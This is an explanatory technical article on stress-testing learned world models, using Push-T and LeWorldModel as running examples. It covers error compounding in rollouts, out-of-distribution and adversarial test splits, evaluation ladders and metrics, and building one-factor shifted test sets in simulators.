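# Stress-testing world models on adversarial and out-of-distribution test splits

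## What a world model is and what a stress test of one consists of

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. For example, a robot arm's controller can use one to compare where a block would end up after each of several pushes before the arm moves. Modern world models are neural networks trained on recorded data, often video. A stress test evaluates a world model under conditions chosen to expose failures that an ordinary test set would miss. For the robot arm, the test might change the colour of the table, use a block with an unfamiliar shape, or include a push that does not appear in the training data.

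Most world models have two main parts, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a paper on their open-source platform for building and testing such models, define as follows. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the observation at time $t$, for instance a camera image $o_t$, into an internal state $s_t$, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. A predictor $\mathcal{P}$ takes that state and an action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate of the next state:

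$$s_t = \mathcal{E}(o_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}(s_t, a_t).$$

A policy or a planner, separate from both parts, chooses the actions. A policy is a rule or network that maps observations to actions, while a planner searches for good actions by trying them out inside the world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the world model from the agent in the same way.

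### The Push-T task

Push-T is a small simulated task that many groups use to compare their world models. A blue dot moves around a flat canvas and can affect a T-shaped block only by pushing it. In the version from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the system receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and both the dot and the T must reach their goal positions within 25 steps. Zhou and colleagues made their 18,500 training trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. The usual measure is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

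To plan on this task, LeWorldModel, a compact model from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), first encodes the current image and the goal image as states. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, and the predictor runs each one forward for five steps, which cover 25 time steps of the simulator. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal state. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, draws 300 new ones from a distribution fitted to them, and repeats this up to 30 times (the cross-entropy method). The dot then carries out the whole plan, and planning starts again from a new image. The procedure doesn't check the predictions against the simulator until that image arrives.

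A success rate therefore measures the model and the planner together. On Two-Room, a simple navigation task, LeWorldModel planned worse than a rival called PLDM, although its internal states encoded the agent's position at least as accurately as PLDM's did. Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the weaker result.

### The main kinds of world model

The term "world model" covers much more than this pipeline. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify six kinds of object that researchers call world models, including engines that produce synthetic training data.

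Latent-dynamics agents learn a policy from trajectories that their world model generates. The Dreamer series is the standard example. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned in this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training.

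Feature-prediction models predict a compact description of the next image rather than its pixels. DINO-WM takes its description from DINOv2, a vision network already trained on more than 100 million images, and keeps that network frozen while training only the predictor. LeWorldModel trains the predictor together with the encoder, which produces the description. The encoder could then give every image the same description, making prediction perfect but the model useless, so the training objective includes a penalty against this. Low prediction error alone therefore does not guarantee that a model is useful.

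Action-conditioned video models, such as Genie 3, generate the next frames directly. Hafner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models of this type could generate varied scenes but still struggled with the exact physics of objects in contact. When Zhou and colleagues trained a video model to predict Push-T frames from actions, its output drifted from the true frames over long predictions.

### Open loop, closed loop and the growth of errors

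That drift comes from rollouts, in which each of the model's predictions becomes the input for the next. In open-loop evaluation, as Yu and colleagues define it, the model predicts from a true history. Closed-loop evaluation uses rollouts, and a policy acts on the histories the model generates, so the model has to stay coherent on its own output. Yu and colleagues report that many world models look strong in open loop but degrade sharply in closed loop. The terms are not settled. The DINO-WM and LeWorldModel papers use "open-loop" for rollouts on the model's own output, since no fresh observation corrects them. Yu and colleagues' usage is more convenient for testing because it separates evaluations by where the model's input comes from.

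LeWorldModel's training loss compares $\mathcal{P}(s_t, a_t)$ with the true next state, where $s_t$ always comes from a real image. When planning, the planner computes $\mathcal{P}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$, where $\hat{s}_t$ is a predicted state. So even on a familiar scene, planning gives the predictor a kind of input it was never trained on.

A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the predictor errs by at most $\epsilon$ when its input is correct, and suppose that two input states a distance $d$ apart lead to outputs at most $Ld$ apart. At each step of a rollout the old error grows by a factor of up to $L$ and a new error of up to $\epsilon$ joins it. Writing $e_H$ for the error after $H$ steps,

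$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth, following a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. Let $\epsilon$ be 1% of the width of the Push-T canvas. With $L = 1.5$, the bound is 13% of the canvas width after five steps and exceeds the full width after ten. With $L = 1$, it is 5% after five steps and 10% after ten. With $L = 0.5$, it stays below 2% for a rollout of any length.

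Prediction errors don't always grow out of control during a rollout. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) trained one-step networks on simple linear systems with adjustable stability and measured the rollout error. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, but accuracy fell quickly as the systems approached instability. Across the experiments, the dynamics of the system mattered more than the design of the model. Push-T probably combines stable dynamics with dynamics close to instability. The dot is easy to track as it moves through empty space, but near a corner of the T, a tiny error in its position can change which way the block turns, or whether the dot touches it at all.

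Planning also adds a bias. The search on Push-T can consider 9,000 candidate sequences and favours those with the best predicted outcomes, which gives an advantage to sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. Frequent replanning limits the damage. Another remedy is to make the model more tolerant of small flaws in its own earlier output, which Hafner and colleagues do by slightly corrupting the past frames that Dreamer 4 receives during a rollout.

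### Kinds of test, and two kinds of robustness

Every test of a world model has some relation to the training distribution, which is the process that produced the training data. A split is a fixed part of the data or test conditions that the evaluator sets aside for training or testing.

| Kind of test | Where the cases come from | Example on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution split | The same source and range of conditions as the training data | Expert episodes that the developers kept out of training |
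| Out-of-distribution (OOD) split | Conditions that differ from the training data in a way the evaluator has chosen or identified | A recoloured canvas, a larger dot, a block of another shape |
| Adversarial split | A search for inputs on which a model fails | Start images with the small pixel changes that spoil the prediction most |
| Red-teaming | An open-ended search by people or automated tools, with no fixed set to score | A tester who rearranges the scene at will until a plan goes wrong |

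The ordinary Push-T test is in-distribution by design. For LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues take the start from a recorded trajectory and the goal from a later moment in the same trajectory, which guarantees that the goal is reachable and that both images resemble the data. An OOD split deliberately removes some of that resemblance. In PushObj, a variant by Zhou and colleagues, the model trains on four block shapes and is tested on two others, which was hard for every method they tried. The stable-worldmodel platform lets an evaluator change properties of the dot, the block, the goal and the background. A change in behaviour is also a distribution shift. If all the training data come from experts, a trajectory of random pushes is out-of-distribution even when every colour and shape stays the same.

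OOD and adversarial splits measure different quantities. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ its input, $y$ the true outcome and $\ell$ the error. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $P'$ the shifted one, and $B$ the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that an attack may make. The contrast is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P'}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]}_{\text{average-case error under a shift}} \quad \text{versus} \quad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le B} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]}_{\text{worst-case error within a budget}}.$$

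The left-hand side averages over cases that nobody picked to make this particular model fail, and the average can hide a few very large errors. The right-hand side uses the largest error for each case. Neither number bounds the other in general. A new canvas colour changes most of the pixels, which puts it far outside any small budget, so a model can withstand every tiny perturbation and still fail on a blue background. Another model may handle every background but fail when a faint pixel pattern is added. In practice the worst case is also an estimate. A search such as a gradient attack finds some damaging $\delta$ but cannot guarantee that it is the most damaging one, so the true worst-case error may be higher than the reported figure.

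### Why a good score on held-out data is too little

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explained why developers need benchmarks of corrupted photographs, which already existed. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The model it returns depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The possible models may disagree on inputs the data don't cover.

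Their simplest example is a small model of the dynamics of an epidemic. Early on, the growth rate of infections depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of these rates have the same difference and fit the early counts equally well, but two such pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

They then tested large networks. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed between runs. On the ordinary test set the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All the copies got much worse, but the more important result is that the spread grew more than twentyfold. A copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably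 predict its accuracy on corrupted images, so a developer who chose the copy with the best ordinary score would have been picking more or less at random for accuracy on pixelated images. If all the copies had failed to the same degree, the more likely cause would have been a misleading pattern in the training data that every copy learned.

In a theoretical analysis of a simplified neural network, D'Amour and colleagues also showed that one can choose a small constant shift of the inputs that triples the error of one trained network but barely changes the error of other, equally accurate networks. An adversarial split built against one model is therefore evidence about that model, and its difficulty for other models has to be measured separately.

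None of their experiments involved a world model, but the reasoning carries over because encoders and predictors come from the same sort of training. Results on Push-T offer at least a suggestive parallel. LeWorldModel and PLDM had the same baseline success rate, 50.8%, but when Maes and colleagues changed the shape of the dot, LeWorldModel scored 26% and PLDM scored 52%. The two models differ in training method as well as seed, so the gap shows that they diverge under stress but doesn't isolate the cause.

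### Testing the model and testing with the model

"Stress testing with world models" can also mean using a world model to test something else, such as a driving policy. Yu and colleagues list policy evaluation and safety testing among the uses of a world model. A company might run its driving policy inside a learned video model of traffic, simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and record whether the simulated car brakes. This tests the policy, with the world model standing in for the road. A stress test of the world model itself checks its predictions against a trusted simulator or recordings of the real environment.

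Suppose a Push-T policy fails inside a learned world model when the block has an odd shape. The policy may have pushed badly, or the model may have moved the block in a way that no real block would move, and the run alone cannot show which. Errors in the policy's favour are more dangerous, because a policy that fails on a real table will pass in the model. Anyone who uses a world model to test policies therefore needs evidence that its predictions hold under the test conditions. For safety work, those conditions are mostly rare events, of which the training data contain few examples or none.

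## Deciding what the model is for and what to measure

A world model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a Push-T model that predicts the position of the T accurately but makes the canvas look flat and artificial could work well for planning and still disappoint anyone who wanted realistic video. An evaluator therefore starts by writing down the claim the test has to support, then chooses the measurements.

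### The decision contract

Yu and colleagues argue that a world model's accuracy is meaningful only after the evaluator has specified a family of tasks, a class of policies, an action interface, a horizon and a use. They call this specification a decision contract. Possible uses include generating video, comparing policies, planning, training a policy and producing synthetic data.

The class of policies used in a test determines which situations the model has to handle, since a clumsy policy visits states that an expert never reaches. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the policies that produced the training data, fixed policies of different strengths, policies that depart from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. The action interface also matters. If the evaluator sends commands directly, the result concerns only the world model, whereas using a second network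 to infer the actions from video tests both networks together. The horizon matters because errors can grow during a rollout.

For planning, the model also has to answer a particular kind of question. Let $h$ be the history so far, $F$ the future observations up to the horizon and $A$ a sequence of actions over the same period. Yu and colleagues contrast

$$P(F \mid h) \quad \text{with} \quad P(F \mid h, do(A)).$$

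The left-hand expression describes what usually happens next, while the right-hand one describes what would happen if the agent took these specific actions, whether or not they appear in the data. In expert recordings of Push-T, a dot moving towards the T usually carries on and pushes it, so a model could learn to continue the motion and ignore the action. It would predict held-out expert episodes well, but a planner would get the same forecast for every action it tried. To catch this, an evaluator resets the simulator to one state, runs several actions from it, and checks whether the predicted outcomes differ in the right way.

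### The ladder from plausible video to better decisions

Yu and colleagues arrange the existing kinds of evaluation on a ladder of eight levels, L0 to L7. The Push-T examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Question | Example on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the output look realistic? | The frames look like a Push-T scene |
| L1: logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match a held-out recording? | The predicted frames match an expert episode |
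| L2: semantic alignment | Does the output fit the instruction and the objects? | Asked for a push to the left, the model shows one |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does the output obey physics and geometry? | The T keeps its shape and stays still until the dot touches it |
| L4: action controllability | Does a change of action cause the right change of outcome? | A push on the other arm turns the T the other way |
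| L5: outcome fidelity | Does the model predict success or reward accurately? | The model correctly predicts whether the T ends on the goal |
| L6: policy ranking | Do policies rank the same in the model as in reality? | The better of two pushing policies also does better in the model |
| L7: policy improvement | Does using the model lead to better decisions? | The planner reaches more goals with the model than without it |

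L0 to L3 measure output quality. L4 is the first level at which the evaluator checks the consequences of actions, and Yu and colleagues suggest it as the minimum for a model meant for decisions. The levels are only loosely ordered, since LeWorldModel produces no images during planning, so L0 hardly applies to it, yet it can do well at L7. An L7 result is the most direct evidence but also the hardest to interpret, because the planner, the reward and the data all contribute to it. Results from L4 to L6 help locate its cause.

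Yu and colleagues reviewed recent papers to see which levels researchers test, listing a paper at a level only if it reported a number for that level. About forty of the papers plausibly make claims about decisions. The most common levels were L1 (image error on recordings) and L7 (final task success), and a large fraction of the papers reported only those two. Only about a dozen measured policy ranking, and almost none measured the exploitability gap, which is the amount by which a model overrates plans optimised against it.

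The survey's figures are approximate because it counted kinds of evidence rather than individual false claims and relied on the metrics listed in Yu and colleagues' tables. The figures still show how a paper's evidence can fail to match its claims. A paper may present its model as a tool for comparing policies but support this with video-quality scores. It may also credit the model with improving a policy when the reward function or the choice of data could have caused the improvement.

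Yu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each level so that good video can't make up for bad decisions. For a leaderboard that uses a single number, they suggest pass-or-fail gates at L4, L5 and L6, with a total of zero for any model that fails one. In their example for tabletop robots, the model must order the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time and pairs of policies at least 75% of the time, and its predicted success probabilities must have an average calibration error of at most 0.15. They offer these thresholds as illustrations and advise setting thresholds before the test.

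### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

The argument is older than video world models. In model-based reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next state of an environment, but judge the agent that uses it by the reward it earns. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. For 1,000 models of cartpole, a task where a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared the likelihood each model gave to recorded next states with the reward a planner earned using it. On recordings of expert behaviour, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

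They also deliberately degraded a cartpole model with which the planner had earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, searching for weights that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so anyone choosing between the two models by likelihood would have picked the degraded one. This search proves that such models exist but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. However, the spread among the cartpole and half-cheetah models suggests that milder cases are common.

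*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

The value-equivalence principle gives a precise account of which errors are harmless. Reinforcement learning often estimates the value $v(s)$ of a state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. A Bellman update revises that estimate by looking one step ahead:

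$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state under the chosen policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates. A model can then be wrong about everything that never affects those updates. If the value of a Push-T state depends only on where the dot and the T are, a model that forgets the colour of the canvas is as good as the real environment.

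The equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and value functions. Adding more of either adds conditions, so fewer models qualify. A model that is equivalent for policies that push the T gently may no longer be equivalent once the set includes a policy that strikes it at speed. The contract therefore has to specify a class of policies.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested 55 models with the same planner in a grid world where the parts of the state that affect decisions were known in advance. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant parts alone. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Models that work from camera images are harder to evaluate this way, because the evaluator has to name the relevant parts. Yu and colleagues' contract includes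 an entry for them, with examples such as object positions, contacts and safety limits.

### The common metrics and their blind spots

**Pixel error** is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. Suppose the dot covers 12 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image and differs from the canvas by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the model deletes the dot, the error is $\frac{12}{4096} \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0007$. If it keeps the dot but makes the whole image brighter by 0.03, the error is $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, so this harmless mistake scores worse than deleting the dot.

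**Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares small patches of the predicted and recorded images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. It is less sensitive than pixel error to a slight change in brightness, but most patches on Push-T are still empty canvas. Like pixel error, it compares the prediction with a single recorded future, so a model can get a poor score for predicting a different but possible future.

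**Error restricted to moving regions** leaves the empty canvas out of the average. The evaluator marks the pixels where something moved in the true video and scores only those. But if the T should have stayed still and the model predicts that it slides across the canvas, much of the error may lie outside the marked region. The metric also counts all motion in the true video, whether or not it matters to the task.

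**Video-quality scores** such as the Fréchet video distance (FVD) compare the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones, without checking whether each video matches the actions that should have produced it. Shuffling the action labels among the generated videos would leave the FVD unchanged, even though every video would then show the result of the wrong actions. Rankings by appearance and by usefulness also differ in practice. *WorldArena 2.0* (Shang, Tang et al., 2026) found that the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 led on visual quality, while models built for robotics, such as CtrlWorld and IRASim, were as good or better at predicting trajectories.

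**Judgments by a vision-language model**, an AI model that answers questions about images or video, can cover things that a formula cannot, such as whether a robot followed an instruction. Yu and colleagues warn that such a judge may approve a plausible scene in which the contact or the direction of force is wrong. Shang and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained robot policies inside world models and varied the source of the reward. With Cosmos-Predict 2.5 as the world model, the success rate of a bell-pressing policy rose from 44% to 67% when a small, specialised network gave the reward, but only to 54% when a general vision-language model did. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the general model's lack of training on the task.

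**Success rate** measures what a planner's user cares about, but it depends heavily on the set-up. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports results for three saved versions of the model from a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the Two-Room navigation task. Changing only the distance to the goal moved success between 12% and 54% under one step limit, and between 14% and 80% under another. Chu and colleagues note that an average over many tasks can also hide large differences between them.

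**Agreement in ranking policies** is the share of policy pairs that the model puts in the right order. Five policies make ten pairs, so a model that orders eight pairs correctly scores 80%. If the model overestimated every policy's success by 20 percentage points, the score would not change, so ranking alone cannot show that a policy is safe enough to use. The score is also unstable when the policies are few or similar. A planner that searches for high predicted scores may reach situations that none of the ranked policies visits, and the ranking does not test the model in those situations.

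### Prediction error and planning success on Push-T

Maes and colleagues used their stable-worldmodel platform to check whether prediction error separates successful plans from failed ones. They tested LeWorldModel and PLDM in four regimes of increasing shift: expert trajectories from the training set, held-out expert trajectories, random-action trajectories, and random-action trajectories with varied colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. In each regime they ran 256 trajectories and compared the errors of successful and failed plans. Errors grew with the shift, but for both models the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under the strongest shift.

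Maes and colleagues infer that planning failures come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, not from the size of the prediction error. The overlap alone doesn't establish that, because the harmful part of the error may be too small a share of the total to show up in it.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found evidence for this explanation. They started a simulator from the same state many times, ran $K$ different action sequences, and compared each predicted final state $p_j$ with the encoder's description $z_j$ of the state that actually resulted. The average error splits exactly into two parts:

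$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|p_j - z_j\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar p - \bar z\|^2}_{\text{error shared by all candidates}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|(p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\|^2}_{\text{error in the differences between them}}.$$

A planner chooses among candidate actions, so it depends on the differences between their predicted outcomes. In 14 of the 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, the error shared by all candidates was larger than the error in these differences. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better action choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. But in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel on Push-T, correcting the shared error helped more. With a squared-distance score, a shared error can also change which candidate looks closest to the goal.

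Min and colleagues then examined where LeWorldModel's ranking of candidate plans goes wrong on Push-T. From each start, they ranked 300 candidates by the planner's score and by the block's actual final distance from its goal. The rank correlation was 0.19, and it rose to 0.63 when they replaced the predicted final states with encodings of the real ones. The predictor therefore caused much of the error, but even perfect prediction would have left the planner with an imperfect measure of distance to the goal. On Cube, where a robot moves a block, the correlation was close to zero in both cases, so a better predictor alone would not have helped.

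Prediction error in a model's internal states also has no fixed unit, because each encoder sets its own scale. When Min and colleagues removed the penalty that stops LeWorldModel from encoding every image the same way, prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but planning success also fell on every task.

When a model is used for planning, prediction error is a poor basis for setting a pass mark or comparing models with different encoders. It is still a useful diagnostic because a sudden rise suggests that the inputs have moved away from the training data. The main metric should be success in a trusted environment, supported by a test of whether the model ranks candidate actions correctly from the same starting state. The horizon of that test has to match the intended use. In the Two-Room reproduction, lower one-step error went with better planning when the goal was near, but the two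 most accurate versions did worse than random actions when the goal was far away.

### When visual metrics are the right choice

Some world models exist only to generate video. When a model produces film backgrounds or game scenery, appearance is part of the product and a planner's success rate is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues fully accept this. In their terms, such a model has a contract that L0 to L3 can satisfy, and a mismatch arises only if someone later cites the same scores as evidence that the model can guide a robot.

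Visual metrics can also be useful for models that do guide decisions. They expose gross failures with little effort, and people who inspect rollouts need to recognise what is in them. In some tasks, better predictions also go with more useful models. Shang and colleagues added touch sensing to three video models, and the one with the best touch predictions inserted an HDMI connector in 100% of attempts, against 70% and 0% for the others. All three failed every attempt at a second task, lifting a bottle, while a simpler policy with no world model succeeded in 80%. Evaluators can therefore substitute an easier metric for a more demanding one after checking that the two agree on the task.

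### A claim statement for a Push-T planner

The statement below adapts Yu and colleagues' contract to LeWorldModel and uses the planner settings from Maes and colleagues. With those settings, the original colours and expert data, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of 50 episodes. The shift and the pass mark are illustrative.

| Entry | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Use | Planning |
| Tasks | Simulated Push-T, with starts from held-out expert episodes and goals from 25 steps later in the same episode |
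| Policy class | A cross-entropy planner with 300 candidates, 30 of them kept in each round, and up to 30 rounds |
| Action interface | Movement commands for the dot, sent directly to the simulator |
| Horizon | Plans of 25 steps, with a limit of 50 steps per episode |
| Variables that matter | Position of the dot, and position and angle of the T |
| Training data | Camera images and actions from expert demonstrations, without rewards |
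| Shift | Colour of the canvas only |
| Uncertainty estimate | None |
| Main metric | Success rate on the same start and goal pairs, with original and altered canvases |
| Diagnostics | Rank correlation between the planner's scores and the true distances to the goal, and prediction error |
| Pass mark | A fall in success of no more than 10 percentage points |
| Outside the claim | Other shifts, other planners, longer horizons and physical robots |

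The claim is that LeWorldModel's success rate with this planner on simulated Push-T drops by no more than 10 percentage points when only the canvas colour changes.

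## Building shifted test sets in a simulator by changing one factor at a time

To check whether LeWorldModel still plans well when the canvas changes colour, an evaluator needs two sets of Push-T episodes that differ only in that colour. Simulators suit this work because the evaluator can set each property of a scene separately and reuse the same starting state. On a real table, a new tablecloth would probably change the friction as well as the colour.

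### The procedure

The evaluator first lists the factors of variation, which are the properties of the environment that can change while the rest stay fixed. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, an earlier paper on their platform, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) sort them into visual factors such as colour and lighting, geometric factors such as size and position, and physical factors such as friction and mass. A new canvas colour does not affect how the T-shaped block moves, so the model only has to ignore the change. A heavier block looks the same but moves differently, and a larger block changes both the image and the motion.

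Some factors are hard to classify. Maes and colleagues list shape as visual, but changing a block's shape also changes where the dot touches it and how the block turns. An evaluator can check by running the same actions in the simulator before and after the change. If every object ends up in the same place, the change is purely visual.

The next step is to establish which values of each factor the training data contain. According to galilai-group's documentation for the platform, Push-T by default varies only the starting positions of the dot and the block and the block's starting angle. Data recorded with these settings contain only one value each for the colour, size and shape of every object, so any other value lies outside the training range. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) changes one factor at a time in Push-T, using the following test values.

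| Factor | Group | Training value | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the dot | Appearance | Blue | Red, yellow, black |
| Colour of the block | Appearance | Slate grey | Red, blue, black |
| Colour of the goal marker | Appearance | Light green | Red, blue, black |
| Colour of the canvas | Appearance | White | Red, blue, black |
| Distracting object | Appearance | None | Grey, magenta |
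| Size of the dot | Scale | 40 | 20, 60 |
| Size of the block | Scale | 40 | 20, 60 |
| Shape of the dot | Shape | Circle | L, square, plus |
| Shape of the block | Shape | T | L, square, I |

Testing several strengths of a change shows where performance starts to fall. When Maes and colleagues added distracting squares to Push-T, the models still performed well with a few but got worse rapidly as the number grew. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding a world model's errors, varies two factors separately in a simple grid world. One is the number of objects, which gives the model more to predict, and the other is the number of floor tiles that change colour at random, which makes the future harder to predict.

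A large change in the simulator's units can have little effect on the model. LeWorldModel kept a high success rate on green canvases but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that green was easier because the ordinary scene already contains a green goal marker. An evaluator who tried only green would have wrongly concluded that the model can handle new canvas colours in general.

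The best way to hold everything else constant is to build pairs of test cases that differ in only one factor. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) started from 40 clean images of a simulated robot and produced 1,200 altered images of the same simulator states, changing the lighting, background, sensor noise or camera viewpoint at several strengths. Any difference in the encoder's output within a pair then comes from the alteration. On Push-T, both members of a pair need the same start, goal, planner settings and random seed. If the canvas colour changes, it also needs to change in the goal image. When the current image shows a blue canvas and the goal image a white one, no action can make them match, so the test measures the effect of the mismatch as well as the effect of the blue canvas.

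Finally, the evaluator confirms that the task can still be solved. On Push-T, evaluators usually take the start and goal from one recorded trajectory, as galilai-group's *Get started with stable-worldmodel in minutes* also recommends. This still guarantees a reachable goal when only a colour changes. It does not guarantee one when the change affects how the block moves, because the recorded actions would move a larger or heavier block somewhere else. For a geometric or physical factor, the evaluator therefore records new trajectories under the changed setting and takes starts and goals from those. The new episodes no longer pair exactly with the original ones, so the two sets have to be similar on average instead.

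The scoring rule needs the same check. According to the galilai-group documentation, a Push-T episode succeeds if the block ends within 20 pixels and about 20 degrees of its target. Taken literally, this means a square block that ends a quarter-turn from its target fails, even though the final image would match the goal image exactly. The problem is probably rare when the goal is only 25 steps away, but the evaluator can remove it by treating equivalent angles as equal.

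### The factor-of-variation interface of stable-worldmodel

The stable-worldmodel platform gives each environment a list of named factors that the evaluator can change. Push-T has 16, including `block.scale` and `background.color`. Two-Room has 17, including the number of doors, wall thickness and agent speed. For a simulated humanoid, the evaluator can change the floor friction or torso density, or lock the left knee. The Push-T list doesn't include friction or mass, so testing a purely physical change requires another environment or an edit to the simulator.

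The evaluator can fix a factor's value or let the platform draw it at random. Either way, the platform applies the value at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Maes and colleagues point out that a failure therefore reflects a lasting change in the environment rather than fresh noise at every step. Changes made during an episode require a different kind of test.

Random draws help vary training data but are less useful for a one-factor test. The size of the Push-T block ranges from 20 to 60, with a default of 40. If the draws are uniform, a quarter of them fall within 5 units of the default, and those episodes hardly test a shift. Fixed values avoid this and let other groups repeat the test. People who add their own environments can also attach a condition to a factor, and the platform redraws until the value meets it. For example, a condition could rule out starts in which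 the dot overlaps the block.

Some simulators, such as Atari games that run from closed program files, offer no access to their internals. For these, the platform provides 11 visual wrappers, small programs that alter each image after the simulator draws it and before the model receives it. They can add noise or blur, shift the picture, replace a background of a given colour or cover parts of the scene with patches. Several wrappers sample new settings for every episode, so a comparison of two models should use the same seeds. A patch may hide the one object the task depends on, which makes the task unsolvable from that image.

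A program that alters actions before they reach the simulator can change how objects move, which an image wrapper cannot do. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) used this method to shift the dynamics of a simulated robot arm by rotating, scaling or offsetting its commands. If the arm moves half as far as commanded, this is equivalent to a change in physics for the model.

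### ACWM-Phys

Push-T involves only one kind of physics, rigid objects that push each other. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with eight simulated environments and more than 15,000 trajectories. It covers rigid objects, deformable objects, particles such as sand and water, and the motion of jointed arms. Each environment has one shifted test set, designed around a physically meaningful property instead of random disturbances.

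They trained a separate video model of about 200 million parameters for each environment. The model receives the first frame and the full sequence of actions, and generates the remaining frames. Besides structural similarity, Xue and colleagues report an error that gives more weight to pixels where something moved. Leaving out the colour channels, the weight of pixel $p$ and the resulting error are

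$$w_p = 0.01 + \max_t |o_{t,p} - o_{1,p}|, \qquad \text{moving-region error} = \frac{\sum_{t,p} w_p\,(\hat o_{t,p} - o_{t,p})^2}{\sum_{t,p} w_p},$$

where $o$ is the true video and $\hat o$ the predicted one. The table gives this error in units of 0.001, with the ordinary test set before the arrow and the shifted one after it.

| Environment | Shift | Moving-region error | Structural similarity |
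|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | Cubes near the table's edges, or a new number of cubes | 11.43 → 7.47 | 0.955 → 0.954 |
| Stack Cube | New directions for placing the cube | 10.93 → 13.40 | 0.889 → 0.872 |
| Push Rope | A 3.1 m rope after training on 2.0 to 2.8 m | 2.61 → 12.86 | 0.988 → 0.985 |
| Cloth Move | A new cloth size and starting layout | 63.68 → 93.67 | 0.920 → 0.864 |
| Push Sand | More sand, or a new layout of it | 6.22 → 15.54 | 0.975 → 0.941 |
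| Pour Water | Much more or much less water | 11.81 → 14.21 | 0.911 → 0.874 |
| Robot Arm | Targets in a wider workspace | 13.45 → 53.80 | 0.969 → 0.902 |
| Reacher (a two-link arm) | Goals in corner regions | 5.63 → 8.89 | 0.992 → 0.992 |

The error rose most for the robot arm and the cloth. Reacher changed least on the measures that cover the whole image. Its structural similarity stayed the same, and its ordinary pixel error rose only from 0.260 to 0.272. But its moving-region error grew by 58%, compared with 47% for the cloth. Whether Reacher counts as more robust than the cloth therefore depends on whether the evaluator compares absolute or percentage increases, and it is better to decide this before seeing the results.

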